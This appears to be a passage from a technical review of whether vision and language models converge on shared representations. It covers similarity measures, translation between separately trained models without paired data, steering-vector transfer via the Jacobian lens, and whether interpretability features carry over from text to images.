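Koepke and colleagues measured alignment between DINOv2, a vision model, and 12 language models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Alignment rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It remained well below the agreement between two good vision models, which Koepke and colleagues treat as a ceiling. Language models given the same captions agreed closely with each other at every length, so the captions contained details that language models represent consistently.

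The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Image–text agreement reached 83% to 92% of the vision ceiling by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA. The figures differ because CKA gives most weight to a few large differences between items, while RSA gives equal weight to the order of every pair of distances.

To see how this works, sort each model's embedding space into directions, from the one along which items vary most to the one along which they vary least. Let $u_i$ list the items' positions along direction $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat\lambda_i$ be the variance along it, scaled so that the squares of all the $\hat\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Then

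$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i^{X}\,\hat\lambda_j^{Y}\,\bigl(u_i^{X}\cdot u_j^{Y}\bigr)^2 .$$

CKA compares each direction in one model with each direction in the other and multiplies each term by both directions' variances, so the directions with the most variance dominate. The top three directions held 27% of the variance in DINOv2 and 31% in OpenLLaMA, but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

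CKA and RSA can give very different scores for the same two models. Suppose that both models sort many items into the same ten equal categories. The categories are all about equally far apart, the items within each are very close together, and the small remaining differences are unrelated in the two models. CKA is then close to 1. But RSA also depends on how pairs with almost equal distances are ranked, such as dog–car and cat–boat, and those rankings are unrelated in the two models. The rankings match only in placing pairs within a category closer than pairs across categories. Only a tenth of all pairs are within a category, so RSA is just 0.27.

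Koepke and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when they kept only the top three directions of each model, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest, while CKA changed by only 0.01. The smaller directions are similar across pairs of vision models and across pairs of language models, so they are not noise. Including them lowered RSA between two models of the same modality by at most 0.02.

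This supports the view that image and text models share coarse structure and organise the details differently, but two other results complicate it. When Koepke and colleagues compared only the average of the images in each category, RSA was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared images only within a category, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling. Both results are closer to the ceiling than the overall figure, which was 51% to 58% of it.

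With 1,000 categories, fewer than one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same category, so the low overall figure must come largely from how individual pictures relate to pictures in other categories. A vision model may, for example, place a dog on a beach closer to boats than a language model does, even if both place the average dog in the same position relative to the average boat. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the best layers separately for each measure.

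### Shared links and shared directions

Two papers from September 2026 defend a stronger form of convergence than Gröger's. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores the sizes of distances.

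A minimum spanning tree links a set of items so that every item can be reached from every other and the total length of the links is as small as possible. For $n$ items, it has $n-1$ links. You et al. measured the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this share generally rose with model ability, as the neighbour score did. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the scores dropped and the trend flattened.

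Their length requirement is severe. A shared link counts in full if its length is the same in both models, after adjusting for overall scale, and otherwise by

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

In this formula, $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the most tolerant setting ($\tau=1$) but less than 0.01% at the middle one ($\tau=0.01$). The results at the stricter settings show that the distances are not nearly identical, but few people would have expected them to be. These results are less informative about whether the distances are roughly similar.

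The evidence for global structure is also weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image–text pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those shared by the two trees. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but their match rate showed no clear trend with model size. So the new spanning-tree score mostly measures the same thing as the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$.

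Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare directions instead of distances. Two maps of a city may put the station at different points on the page, yet agree on the direction from the station to the museum. For each pair of models, Shang and colleagues first rescaled the embeddings so that they varied equally in every direction they kept, then fitted one rotation or reflection on some of the items. On the other items, they measured the cosine of the angle between the step from $i$ to $j$ in one model and the same step in the other:

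$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j).$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers tested 25 vision models and 19 language models on individual items and on concepts, representing each concept as the average of its members.

| Pair of models | Individual items | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and vision | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Language and language | 0.73 | 0.91 |
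| Vision and language | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement comes from learning. Llama 3 agreed with a vision model from the DINO family, which learned without captions, almost as well (0.306) as with CLIP, which learned from them (0.311), so the agreement also doesn't depend on captions.

This is good evidence that separately trained models share some global geometry, because a single rotation had to work for items it was not fitted on. But the alignment is only partial. A cosine of 0.49 is an angle of about 61 degrees, and 0.31 is about 72 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. Agreement was also higher for concepts than for individual items, as in Koepke's comparison of category averages. Shang and colleagues did not compute neighbour scores or CKA, so it is unclear whether directions still agree where those measures find little agreement.

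Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a model can use the shared directions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, they report that one rotation can map steering vectors from a text-only model into models that process images.

### Asking a text model to see or hear

All the scores so far come from a language model that reads a caption once. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Wang, Isola and Cheung, two of whom helped propose the Platonic hypothesis, let the model continue writing. They used Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text, and averaged the model's internal states over the 128 tokens it wrote after each caption. This alone brought its representations closer to those of vision and audio models.

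They then added a cue to the prompt, asking the model to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. The "see" cue made the largest Qwen3 model's representations more similar to those of DINOv2 and less similar to those of BEATs, a model trained on sounds. The "hear" cue had the opposite effect.

One caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the language model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food, as in the vision model.

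The effect of the cues depended on what the model wrote. They lowered alignment when Wang and colleagues measured a single pass through the caption. Alignment also dropped when they rewrote the model's text without sensory words. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered alignment too, so the descriptions had to suit the scene.

These results suggest that the original test underestimated how much information text-only models contain about appearance and sound. They are weaker evidence that the models already have a visual representation that the cue activates. A simpler explanation is that the cue makes the model write a longer, more visual caption, drawing on text about fried rice in its training data. In that case, the benefit should level off as it did with Koepke's longer captions. Wang and colleagues found that alignment can fall again when the text becomes very long, but they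 attribute this to the generated text straying from the original caption.

### Video and sound

Researchers have measured video and audio less thoroughly than images. Koepke and colleagues compared Gemma 2, a language model, with a video model and an audio model, using galleries of up to 100,000 clips each. As with images, agreement on a few nearest neighbours fell as the gallery grew, while agreement on the nearest 1% of the gallery stayed steady. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with the video model but no better with the audio model. The audio captions were very short, which may have limited the scores for every language model.

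Gröger and colleagues also tested video. After calibration, the neighbour score rose with the language model's ability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller ones scored low with every language model, perhaps because they represented the videos too poorly for a better language model to help. CKA again showed no trend. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern with video as with images, in which the models agreed on links but much less on lengths.

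### Shared causes other than reality

Even when models do agree, the cause may be overlap in their training data rather than the structure of the world. Developers collect both photographs and text largely from the internet. Koepke and colleagues say this overlap would lead us to expect agreement on broad categories. For example, if travel sites show beaches with palm trees and travel writers mention them together, both models will learn the association, regardless of how common palm trees are on real beaches.

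Landau and Keren suggest a more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. That structure includes people's habits of photographing and writing, which are a confound for the more ambitious version. Ruling out this confound would require images and text from sources with little in common.

Human captions also affect the test itself, because people usually name the main subject of a picture and leave out details such as pose and lighting. The test could therefore show coarse agreement without fine agreement even if the models organised everything in the same way. Koepke's long captions address this problem, because they include many details and still don't close the gap. But Gemini, a model trained on both images and text, wrote those captions, so they may describe pictures in ways that suit vision models better than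 human descriptions would.

Huh and colleagues also worry that models could become more alike because developers make similar choices. Researchers often want systems that resemble human thinking, and they favour designs that run well on available hardware.

Shared architecture can make models' representations similar before any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random weights. By both measures they used, the trained models were less alike than the untrained ones. The untrained versions had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44%.

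The same study found that the trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830). This is some evidence against the idea that models converge because they represent reality accurately. But the pattern was reversed for mathematics problems, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve them correctly.

Architecture is less likely to explain agreement between images and text than agreement among Usama and Chang's models, which all read the same problems. Two similar networks can give similar representations to similar strings of words even when their weights are random, but a photograph and its caption have no such surface resemblance for untrained networks to match. Shang's near-zero scores for untrained networks support this. CKA on 800 items is also vulnerable to Gröger's width effect, although the neighbour scores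 support the same conclusion.

The finding matters more for Koepke's ceiling, because two language models read the same caption and two vision models receive the same pixels. If untrained networks already share most of their neighbours when given the same input, some of the agreement within a modality does not come from what the models have learned. Comparing image–text pairs with that ceiling may therefore exaggerate how differently image and text models have learned to organise the world. Measuring the agreement between two language models that read different captions of the same picture would help.

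### Whether coarse agreement is enough

Koepke and colleagues deny that two models share a representation just because they share coarse categories. This is a fair reply to the claim that models are converging on a single representation of reality, since two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

Requiring two models to agree about which dogs are most alike before we say they share a concept of a dog is a stricter standard than we apply to people. A dog breeder may sort dogs by build and temperament and a child by size and colour, but both have the concept of a dog. They can recognise dogs, tell them from cats and learn from each other that dogs shouldn't eat chocolate. If an image model and a text model both group dogs together and place them nearer to wolves than to cars, it seems reasonable to say that they share a coarse concept of a dog, even if they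 disagree about which two dogs are most alike.

Coarse agreement is also easier to achieve, because overlapping data could produce it, as could any training that rewards telling common things apart. It is therefore weaker evidence that the models have learned the same reality, and it is little evidence that they agree on narrower concepts, such as a spaniel. The correlation of 0.79 between category averages covers ImageNet's many dog breeds, but most of the 1,000 categories are not dogs. Models could reach a high correlation if their broad arrangements of animals and artefacts matched, even if they arranged the breeds differently.

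## Translating and steering between separately trained models

A similarity score can be high even when no usable translation exists. In the example with the dog, wolf, cat, lion and car, the two invented models shared 90% of their nearest neighbours, but the best rotation from one to the other misnamed every animal. Researchers can fit a map between two models and check whether it places new photographs close to the right captions. Steering is an even stricter test, in which researchers add a translated vector to the receiving model's internal state and see whether it changes the output as the model's own vector would.

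### Matching photographs to captions without pairs

Researchers usually fit such a map on examples whose correspondence they know. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, did without them. They took photographs from one half of MS COCO, a collection of captioned images, and captions from the other half, so that no caption belonged to any of the photographs. They then embedded the photographs with seven vision models that had learned without labels or text, including DINOv2, and the captions with three language models. For each pair of models, the method has four steps:

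1. Draw 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random, and sort each set into 30 clusters of similar items.
2. Pair each image cluster with a text cluster so that the CKA between the two sets of cluster centres is as high as possible. Repeat the first two steps 30 times with new samples and average the results.
3. Use this rough correspondence to give each photograph a provisional caption, and find the rotation that best carries the photographs onto those captions.
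4. Apply the rotation, match photographs to captions again, and refit the rotation. Do this 100 times.

The second step works because distances can identify clusters that have no names. Suppose an image model has clusters of dogs, horses and boats. Dogs are 3 units from horses and 8 from boats, and horses are 7 from boats. A text model has clusters A, B and C, where A is 7 from B and 3 from C, and B is 8 from C. Only one pairing fits all three distances: A is horses, B is boats and C is dogs. If horses were also 8 from boats, and A also 8 from B, the method could swap dogs and horses and the distances would fit equally well. Something similar happened when Schnaus and colleagues matched two kinds of measurement on four cell lines. The method separated all four lines but confused two with each other.

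Leibniz proposed much the same strategy for Molyneux's man. The algorithm's task is easier in one respect, because it can compare about 40,000 photographs with as many captions, whereas the man has only two objects.

Schnaus and colleagues scored each map by translating 40,504 new photographs and measuring, for each one, the share of the other photographs' captions that were closer to the translation than the correct caption was. This rank error is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for a random one. It averaged 0.154 over the 21 pairs of models, which means that about 6,200 wrong captions were closer than the correct one on average. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with their captions, scored 0.0006, or about 24 wrong captions closer than the correct one.

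Even a map this rough can still place a photograph in the right category. When the researchers translated photographs into the text space and picked the nearest category description, they got 47.4% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. An earlier paper, *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025), matched whole categories instead of individual items. On that paper's pair of models, the new method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 37.3% to 69.1%.

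The captions don't have to come from the same collection as the photographs. When they came from a collection of paragraph-long descriptions, the average rank error rose to 0.236, mostly because of one way of embedding the text. MPNet, one of the language models, may also have had an advantage because its training data included MS COCO captions. Schnaus and colleagues checked this by using translated captions to guide an image generator. Without any pairs, the generated pictures matched their captions on 59% of automatic questions with MPNet and 44% with Contriever, a text model not trained on those captions. A map that carried no information scored 24% to 27%. Exposure to the captions may therefore explain some of MPNet's advantage, but it doesn't fully explain why the translation worked.

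### What a few pairs add

A few known pairs improve the map because they settle which cluster is which. In a test with DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, Schnaus and colleagues gave their method and seven others between 0 and 1,000 pairs. With up to 20 pairs, their method's rank error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competitor. With 20, it equalled or beat five of the seven competitors given 1,000. With 1,000 pairs, an ordinary rotation fitted on the pairs alone nearly matched their method. So other methods use most of their pairs to recover structure already present in the two spaces.

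### When the method fails

The average of 0.154 includes both successes and failures. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the same method five times on each of the 21 pairs of models and counted a rank error above 0.05 as a failure. The method failed in 68 of the 105 runs.

Every vision model can process the same photographs, and every text model the same captions, so researchers know exactly how embeddings correspond within each group. Yin and colleagues used this to pool the models. They joined each photograph's embeddings from all the vision models into one vector and compressed it to 768 numbers, then did the same for each caption with the text models. They fitted one rotation between the two pooled spaces without any image–text pairs, and derived a map for each pair of models from it.

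| | One pair of models at a time | Pooled models | Rotation fitted on 41,391 true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank error | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Failed runs | 68 of 105 | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 4.3% | 12.1% | 19.3% |
| A right caption ranked first among 5,000 | 6.2% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the individual pairs. Presumably, pooling partly cancels out the quirks of individual models and leaves more of the structure they share. Better maps could connect the same models, so many of the failures must have come from those quirks or from an unlucky search.

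The last column shows that even a rotation fitted with tens of thousands of true pairs usually ranked a wrong caption first, a limit that pooling can't remove. For English and Chinese sentences, the pooled method ranked the right translation first 89.5% of the time without using pairs, close to the 92.9% for a rotation fitted with them. The tests used different collections, but the contrast suggests that a rotation captures much more of what two languages share than of what pictures and text share.

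Yin and colleagues also found cases where a good rotation existed but could not be found from geometry alone. A rotation fitted on true pairs had a rank error of 0.15 for medical scans, including X-rays, and their descriptions, and 0.056 for molecules and their descriptions. Rotations found without pairs had an error of about 0.5 in both cases. A longer search would not have helped, because wrong maps scored higher than the correct one on the quantity the search maximises. A failure to match two spaces without pairs is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

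To find a more general predictor of success, Schnaus and colleagues applied their method to 14 pairings of data from fields including biology, medicine and astronomy. CKA explained 69% of the variance in rank error. Measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in the same blood cells had a CKA of 0.90 and an error of 0.09. Images of galaxies and the spectra of their light had a CKA of 0.18 and an error of 0.57, slightly worse than chance. The error was close to chance in six of the pairings, all of which had a CKA of at most 0.25.

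The relationship is partly built into the method, which begins by maximising the CKA of cluster centres. Researchers also can't use CKA to predict whether the method will work, because calculating it requires true pairs. Still, the successes are evidence against the view that image and text models share only neighbourhoods. The method starts from the distances between broad clusters, so it could hardly work if the models had no common layout at that scale. The successes don't show that bigger models align better, however. Schnaus and colleagues saw no strong tendency in that direction, though they had too few models to settle the point.

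### The Jacobian lens

Finding the right caption tests only where a translated vector lands. To test how the vector affects the model, Murphy and Brostow used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. According to Anthropic, which developed the technique, the J-lens finds, for each word, the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to say that word later.

A language model finishes by giving each word $t$ a score, which depends on the inner product of the last layer's state with a fixed vector $u_t$. Now add a small vector $\delta$ to the state at an earlier layer $\ell$. The layers in between turn this into a change of about $J_\ell\,\delta$ in the final state, where $J_\ell$ is a table of how sensitive each number in the final state is to each number at layer $\ell$. Murphy and Brostow average this table, called the Jacobian, over many texts and positions. Leaving aside a final rescaling,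 the word's score changes by about

$$u_t^{\top}J_\ell\,\delta=v_t^{\top}\delta,\qquad\text{where } v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t .$$

The vector $v_t$ is the word's J-lens vector. A small push in its direction raises the word's score more than a push of the same size in any other direction.

Suppose states have only two numbers, $u_{\text{dog}}=(1,0)$, and the first row of the Jacobian is $(1,2)$. Then $v_{\text{dog}}=(1,2)$. The score for "dog" depends only on the first number of the final state, but at the earlier layer the second number matters twice as much as the first, because later layers feed it into the first.

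Murphy and Brostow compare two models by calculating J-lens vectors for the same words in both, fitting a rotation on some of the words, and testing it on others. Between language models, they fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 with different stems. They measured side effects on other words as well as the effect on the target word, since a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of the rotated vectors correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation captures most of what any linear map can transfer.

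Earlier work had used linear maps to move steering vectors between language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did so with vectors that change the language of a model's reply, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from smaller ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that successful transfer tests what a direction does in the receiving model, not whether the two representations are identical.

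### An elephant in half of the picture

Murphy and Brostow then moved vectors into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision encoder cuts an image into patches and gives each one a vector. These vectors don't correspond to words, so they used the J-lens to trace the scores of possible answers back through the language part of the model to the patch vectors. This gave each word a visual J-lens vector, the direction in which changing the patch vectors makes that word a more likely answer.

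They fitted a rotation from the J-lens vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to these visual vectors, using 1,446 words that did not include the names of the test objects. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to the patches in one half of an image with a dog on each side. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other.

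Across 24 such substitutions and four source models, three of them text-only, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the steered half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% when Qwen3-VL was steered with its own vectors, and 90% when one half really showed the new object. Steering never worked with a rotation fitted on wrongly matched words.

To some extent, the vector simply makes the model more inclined to say "elephant", whatever the picture shows. The same kind of vector made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 26% of tests with a plain grey image. But the researchers also asked questions that did not name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. When the old and new objects called for different answers, the steered model answered as if the new object were there 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced such answers only 17% to 21% of the time. The vector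 must therefore convey information about the object as well as its name.

Much of that information is available from simple word statistics. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the language models' J-lens vectors with GloVe vectors, which come from counts of which words appear together, Qwen3-VL still named the new object in 51% of tests on whole images, compared with 87% for the J-lens vectors. The rotation therefore also transfers something that large language models have learned beyond these counts.

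This experiment can't show that vision and language converge without being trained to, because developers trained Qwen3-VL on images and text together. The experiment with SDXL, an image generator, can't show this either. Rotated vectors replaced the object named in the prompt in 55% of pictures, but SDXL receives its prompts through CLIP's text encoders, so the vectors went from one text model to another.

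### Image classifiers that never received text

For a cleaner test, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifiers learned each category as a number, without its name. A classifier's J-lens vector for a category is the direction that most raises that category's score. The researchers matched categories to words afterwards, fitted rotations on nearly 600 of them, and tested the rotations on 120 others. They excluded from the fit any category closely related to a test category.

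The rotated vectors worked in both directions for all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model. A language model's vector raised a classifier's score for the right category by 3.10 nats (units of natural logarithm) relative to the other categories, which multiplies the odds of that category by about 22. A classifier's vector raised a language model's score for the right word by 3.11 nats.

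The classifiers' own vectors raised the score by 13.5 nats and the language models' own vectors by 15.7, so the rotated vectors had only 23% and 20% of the full effect. The difference in odds is much larger because nats are logarithmic, and an increase of 13.5 nats multiplies the odds by more than 700,000. The best linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so the restriction to rotations explains little of the shortfall.

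Related categories also share about two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers. For example, a vector for one breed of dog would also raise the scores of similar breeds. The target beat all of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The transferred vector mostly conveys the general kind of thing to recognise, consistent with the finding that image and text models agree better on coarse structure than on fine structure.

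This is stronger evidence than similarity scores can provide, because the researchers used a direction from one model to intervene in another, and the output changed as predicted. The classifiers had never learned from text, and only a few of the language models had learned from images. Text and image models can therefore have partly interchangeable representations. But a language model's vector for "elephant" is a weak substitute for a classifier's own. It can shift a score slightly, but it is far from able to replace the classifier's whole representation of an elephant.

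### Models that learned without labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without category labels, so they have no category scores from which to calculate J-lens vectors. Murphy and Brostow added these scores by training a linear classifier on top of each of 14 such models. The models' ordinary activations agreed with those of language models, with a neighbour score of 0.215, close to the 0.227 for vision models trained as classifiers with labels. But their J-lens vectors scored only 0.140, lower than the 0.174 measured after resetting the vision models' layers to random values and retraining the linear classifiers. Larger models scored even lower.

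Schnaus and Yin's groups could translate embeddings from the same families of models into text. The two findings are compatible because embeddings encode the information a model extracts from an image, while J-lens vectors encode how changes inside the model would affect a category score. A model trained without categories may arrange its representations of elephants and dogs much as a language model does, without its layers being organised so that shifting their activations in one direction corresponds to "elephant".

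Another result suggests that the lack of labels is not the whole explanation. V-JEPA 2, a video model, also learned without labels, and its developers later trained a classifier with four attention layers on top of it to recognise actions. Its J-lens vectors aligned with those of video models trained on labels from the start, and rotated vectors steered it successfully. Perhaps a linear classifier is too simple to give useful J-lens vectors. However, the other video models had learned the same list of actions, and Murphy and Brostow do not report a comparison between V-JEPA 2 and language models. Training the larger kind of classifier on DINOv2 and comparing the result with language models would help distinguish the two explanations.

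### Whether labels bring language in

The image classifiers never received the word "elephant", but they were trained on photographs that people had grouped into categories. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so the labels could have given the classifiers some of the structure of language without any text.

Labels define the boundaries between categories but do not directly indicate which categories are similar. Standard training penalises a classifier equally for mistaking a spaniel for a terrier or for a lorry, and renumbering the categories would make no difference. If the classifier nevertheless places spaniels near terriers, it must have learned this from the photographs. The rotation depends on such relations between categories, so its success is evidence that what the classifiers learned from pixels agrees with what language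 models learned from text.

Labels can still shape those relations indirectly. A classifier trained to tell many dog breeds apart has to learn differences in ears and coats that it wouldn't need if all dogs shared one label. People chose the labels from the same vocabulary that fills language models' training data, so both kinds of model learned distinctions that English speakers find worth naming. The tests also cover only concepts that have names, so they provide no evidence about whether the models would agree on, for example, a texture or a pose that no common word describes.

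CLIP's image encoder is read through its text encoder. Murphy and Brostow found that image encoders with random weights, when read this way, agreed with each other about as well as trained ones, so the output stage can contribute much of the agreement. In a similar check on the ImageNet classifiers, randomising their layers cut the steering effect to less than a third. Most of that effect therefore depends on what the layers had learned, though they had learned it in order to predict the labels.

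The newly sighted children in Held's experiment learned to match toy blocks that had no names. A comparable test for models would be to train image classifiers on categories that a program found by grouping similar photographs, and to attach words only afterwards. If vectors from language models steered these classifiers as well as they steer existing ones, the agreement between the models would not depend on human categories. If the vectors no longer steered the classifiers, much of the shared structure would have come from the labels.

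## Whether interpretability findings carry over between modalities

Researchers developed most interpretability tools by studying how models process text. Many models that accept images or speech are built around a language model, so it would be useful if the same tools worked on those inputs too. If they don't, a monitor that catches a dangerous request in writing could miss the same request in a screenshot or a voice message.

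Interpretability tools include probes, features and circuits. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's internal state, such as whether a sentence is about a dog. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers have labelled, for example as "dog". A circuit is a set of components that together account for most of the model's performance on a task.

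Suppose researchers use sentences to find a dog feature in a model, then give the model photographs. The feature's label carries over if the photographs that activate it most strongly show dogs. Its detection accuracy carries over if it distinguishes photographs with dogs from those without about as well as it distinguishes sentences about dogs from other sentences. Its causal effect carries over if strengthening it while the model processes a photograph makes the model answer as though the photograph showed a dog.

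A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The five photographs that activate it most may all show dogs even though it misses most other dogs. It may detect every dog but have no effect, because later layers get the information from elsewhere. Strengthening it may make the model say "dog" even if photographs of dogs never activate it.

### Neurons and features that respond to both

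In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Chris Olah and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. But these neurons were in CLIP's image encoder, which receives only pixels, so they were responding to pictures of words. The finding doesn't show whether CLIP's text encoder represents spiders in the same way.

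In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a more direct example in Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time, so that people can interpret each one. The researchers trained theirs on text alone, but one feature that was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge was also active for photographs of it. When they forced this feature to a high value, Claude began describing itself as the bridge.

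The feature's label clearly carried over to images. But the researchers chose the feature as a striking example, so it is weak evidence of how common such features are.

### The modality gap

Although CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, its image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows how it can arise:

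| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Caption | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |

The first number distinguishes dogs from cats, and the second distinguishes photographs from captions. The dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the cat photograph but −0.8 with its own caption. Training doesn't have to correct this, because it compares photographs only with captions. The dog photograph's inner product is −8 with "dog" and −10 with "cat". The gap between photographs and captions lowers both scores by 9, so the correct caption still scores higher.

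Even this simple gap can make a probe trained on captions fail on photographs. The second number never changes in the captions, so the probe could give it any weight. Suppose it adds the first number to half of the second and labels an input "dog" when the total is above −1.5. It classifies both captions correctly, with totals of −0.5 and −2.5. The photographs' totals are 2.5 and 0.5, so it labels both of them "dog". Subtracting each modality's average embedding first would solve the problem.

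In real models the gap is more than a constant offset. *COMET* (2026) examined a model that embeds sounds and text together, and paired directions in the audio embeddings with directions in the text embeddings. Only about the first 100 of the 1,024 pairs were aligned, and subtracting an average would not align the rest.

### One concept with two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested whether a concept has the same direction in image and text embeddings. For CLIP and three similar models, they trained one sparse autoencoder on images and another on captions. They then looked for an image feature and a text feature that tended to be active on the same photograph–caption pairs.

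Even closely linked features usually pointed in different directions. In CLIP, the activations of an image feature and a text feature for baseball correlated at 0.67, but the features' directions were about 55 degrees apart. The autoencoders' bias terms can absorb a constant offset between image and text embeddings, so a simple modality gap probably doesn't fully explain the angle. Some of it may come from the autoencoders themselves, since two trained on the same images would not learn identical directions either. Measuring the angle between matching features in two such autoencoders would provide a baseline.

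Different directions help explain why a single autoencoder trained on both modalities often learns separate image and text features for one concept, which researchers call a modality split. If the image and text directions have a cosine of $\rho$, an autoencoder with two features can reproduce both exactly. With only one feature, its best compromise is the direction halfway between them, which loses a share

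$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared length of each. For the baseball features, $\rho$ is 0.58, so sharing one feature would lose 21%. Standard training rewards accurate reconstruction and gives no credit for sharing features, so an autoencoder with enough room learns two.

Some researchers add a penalty that encourages sharing. Lee and colleagues instead kept the two autoencoders separate and renumbered the text features so that each had the same number as the image feature it was most often active with. They compared these methods on CLIP, using the same total number of parameters for each:

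| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the better of two penalties | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two autoencoders, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

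Renumbering the features did not change their directions, so the two autoencoders must already have learned many corresponding features. But researchers needed paired photographs and captions to find which features corresponded.

The same approach worked for steering. To push an image's embedding towards an object, Lee and colleagues used captions to choose a text feature, then added the direction of the matching image feature. This retrieved images containing the object more reliably than steering with the shared autoencoders did. The text feature's label therefore carried over to images, although the direction came from the image feature.

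### Whether the split is in the model or the tool

Two autoencoders can find different amounts of shared structure in the same model. A standard autoencoder computes all its features from the input at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes one that picks the feature that best fits the input, subtracts it, and repeats this on what is left. The paper reports that this method found structure shared by image and text embeddings that otherwise looked separate. This may be because the early steps remove whatever marks an input as an image or text, so later steps can pick out the concept.

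In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder were much less specific for images than for text. At layer 15, the similarity score for inputs that activated the same feature was 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also respond to the grass around it. To address this, they grouped neighbouring image patches that the model's attention also linked, and trained the autoencoder to use the same features throughout a group and different features for different groups.

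The overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching region of the image rose from 0.52 to 0.59 at layer 15. At layer 5, the share of features with matching image and text explanations rose by 4.3%, although the new training rule applied only to images. This suggests that poor image features cause some of the mismatch, but the improvement is too small to suggest they cause most of it. Language models wrote and compared the explanations, so the measure depends on their judgement.

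In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so text concepts alone can't reproduce an image embedding exactly. They therefore apply one learned rotation or reflection to the whole concept vocabulary before using it to build image embeddings. If one such transformation suited nearly every concept, a concept's text and image directions would differ mostly because the two modalities use different coordinates, as two separately trained models do. A label found in text would be much harder to apply to images if each concept needed its own correction.

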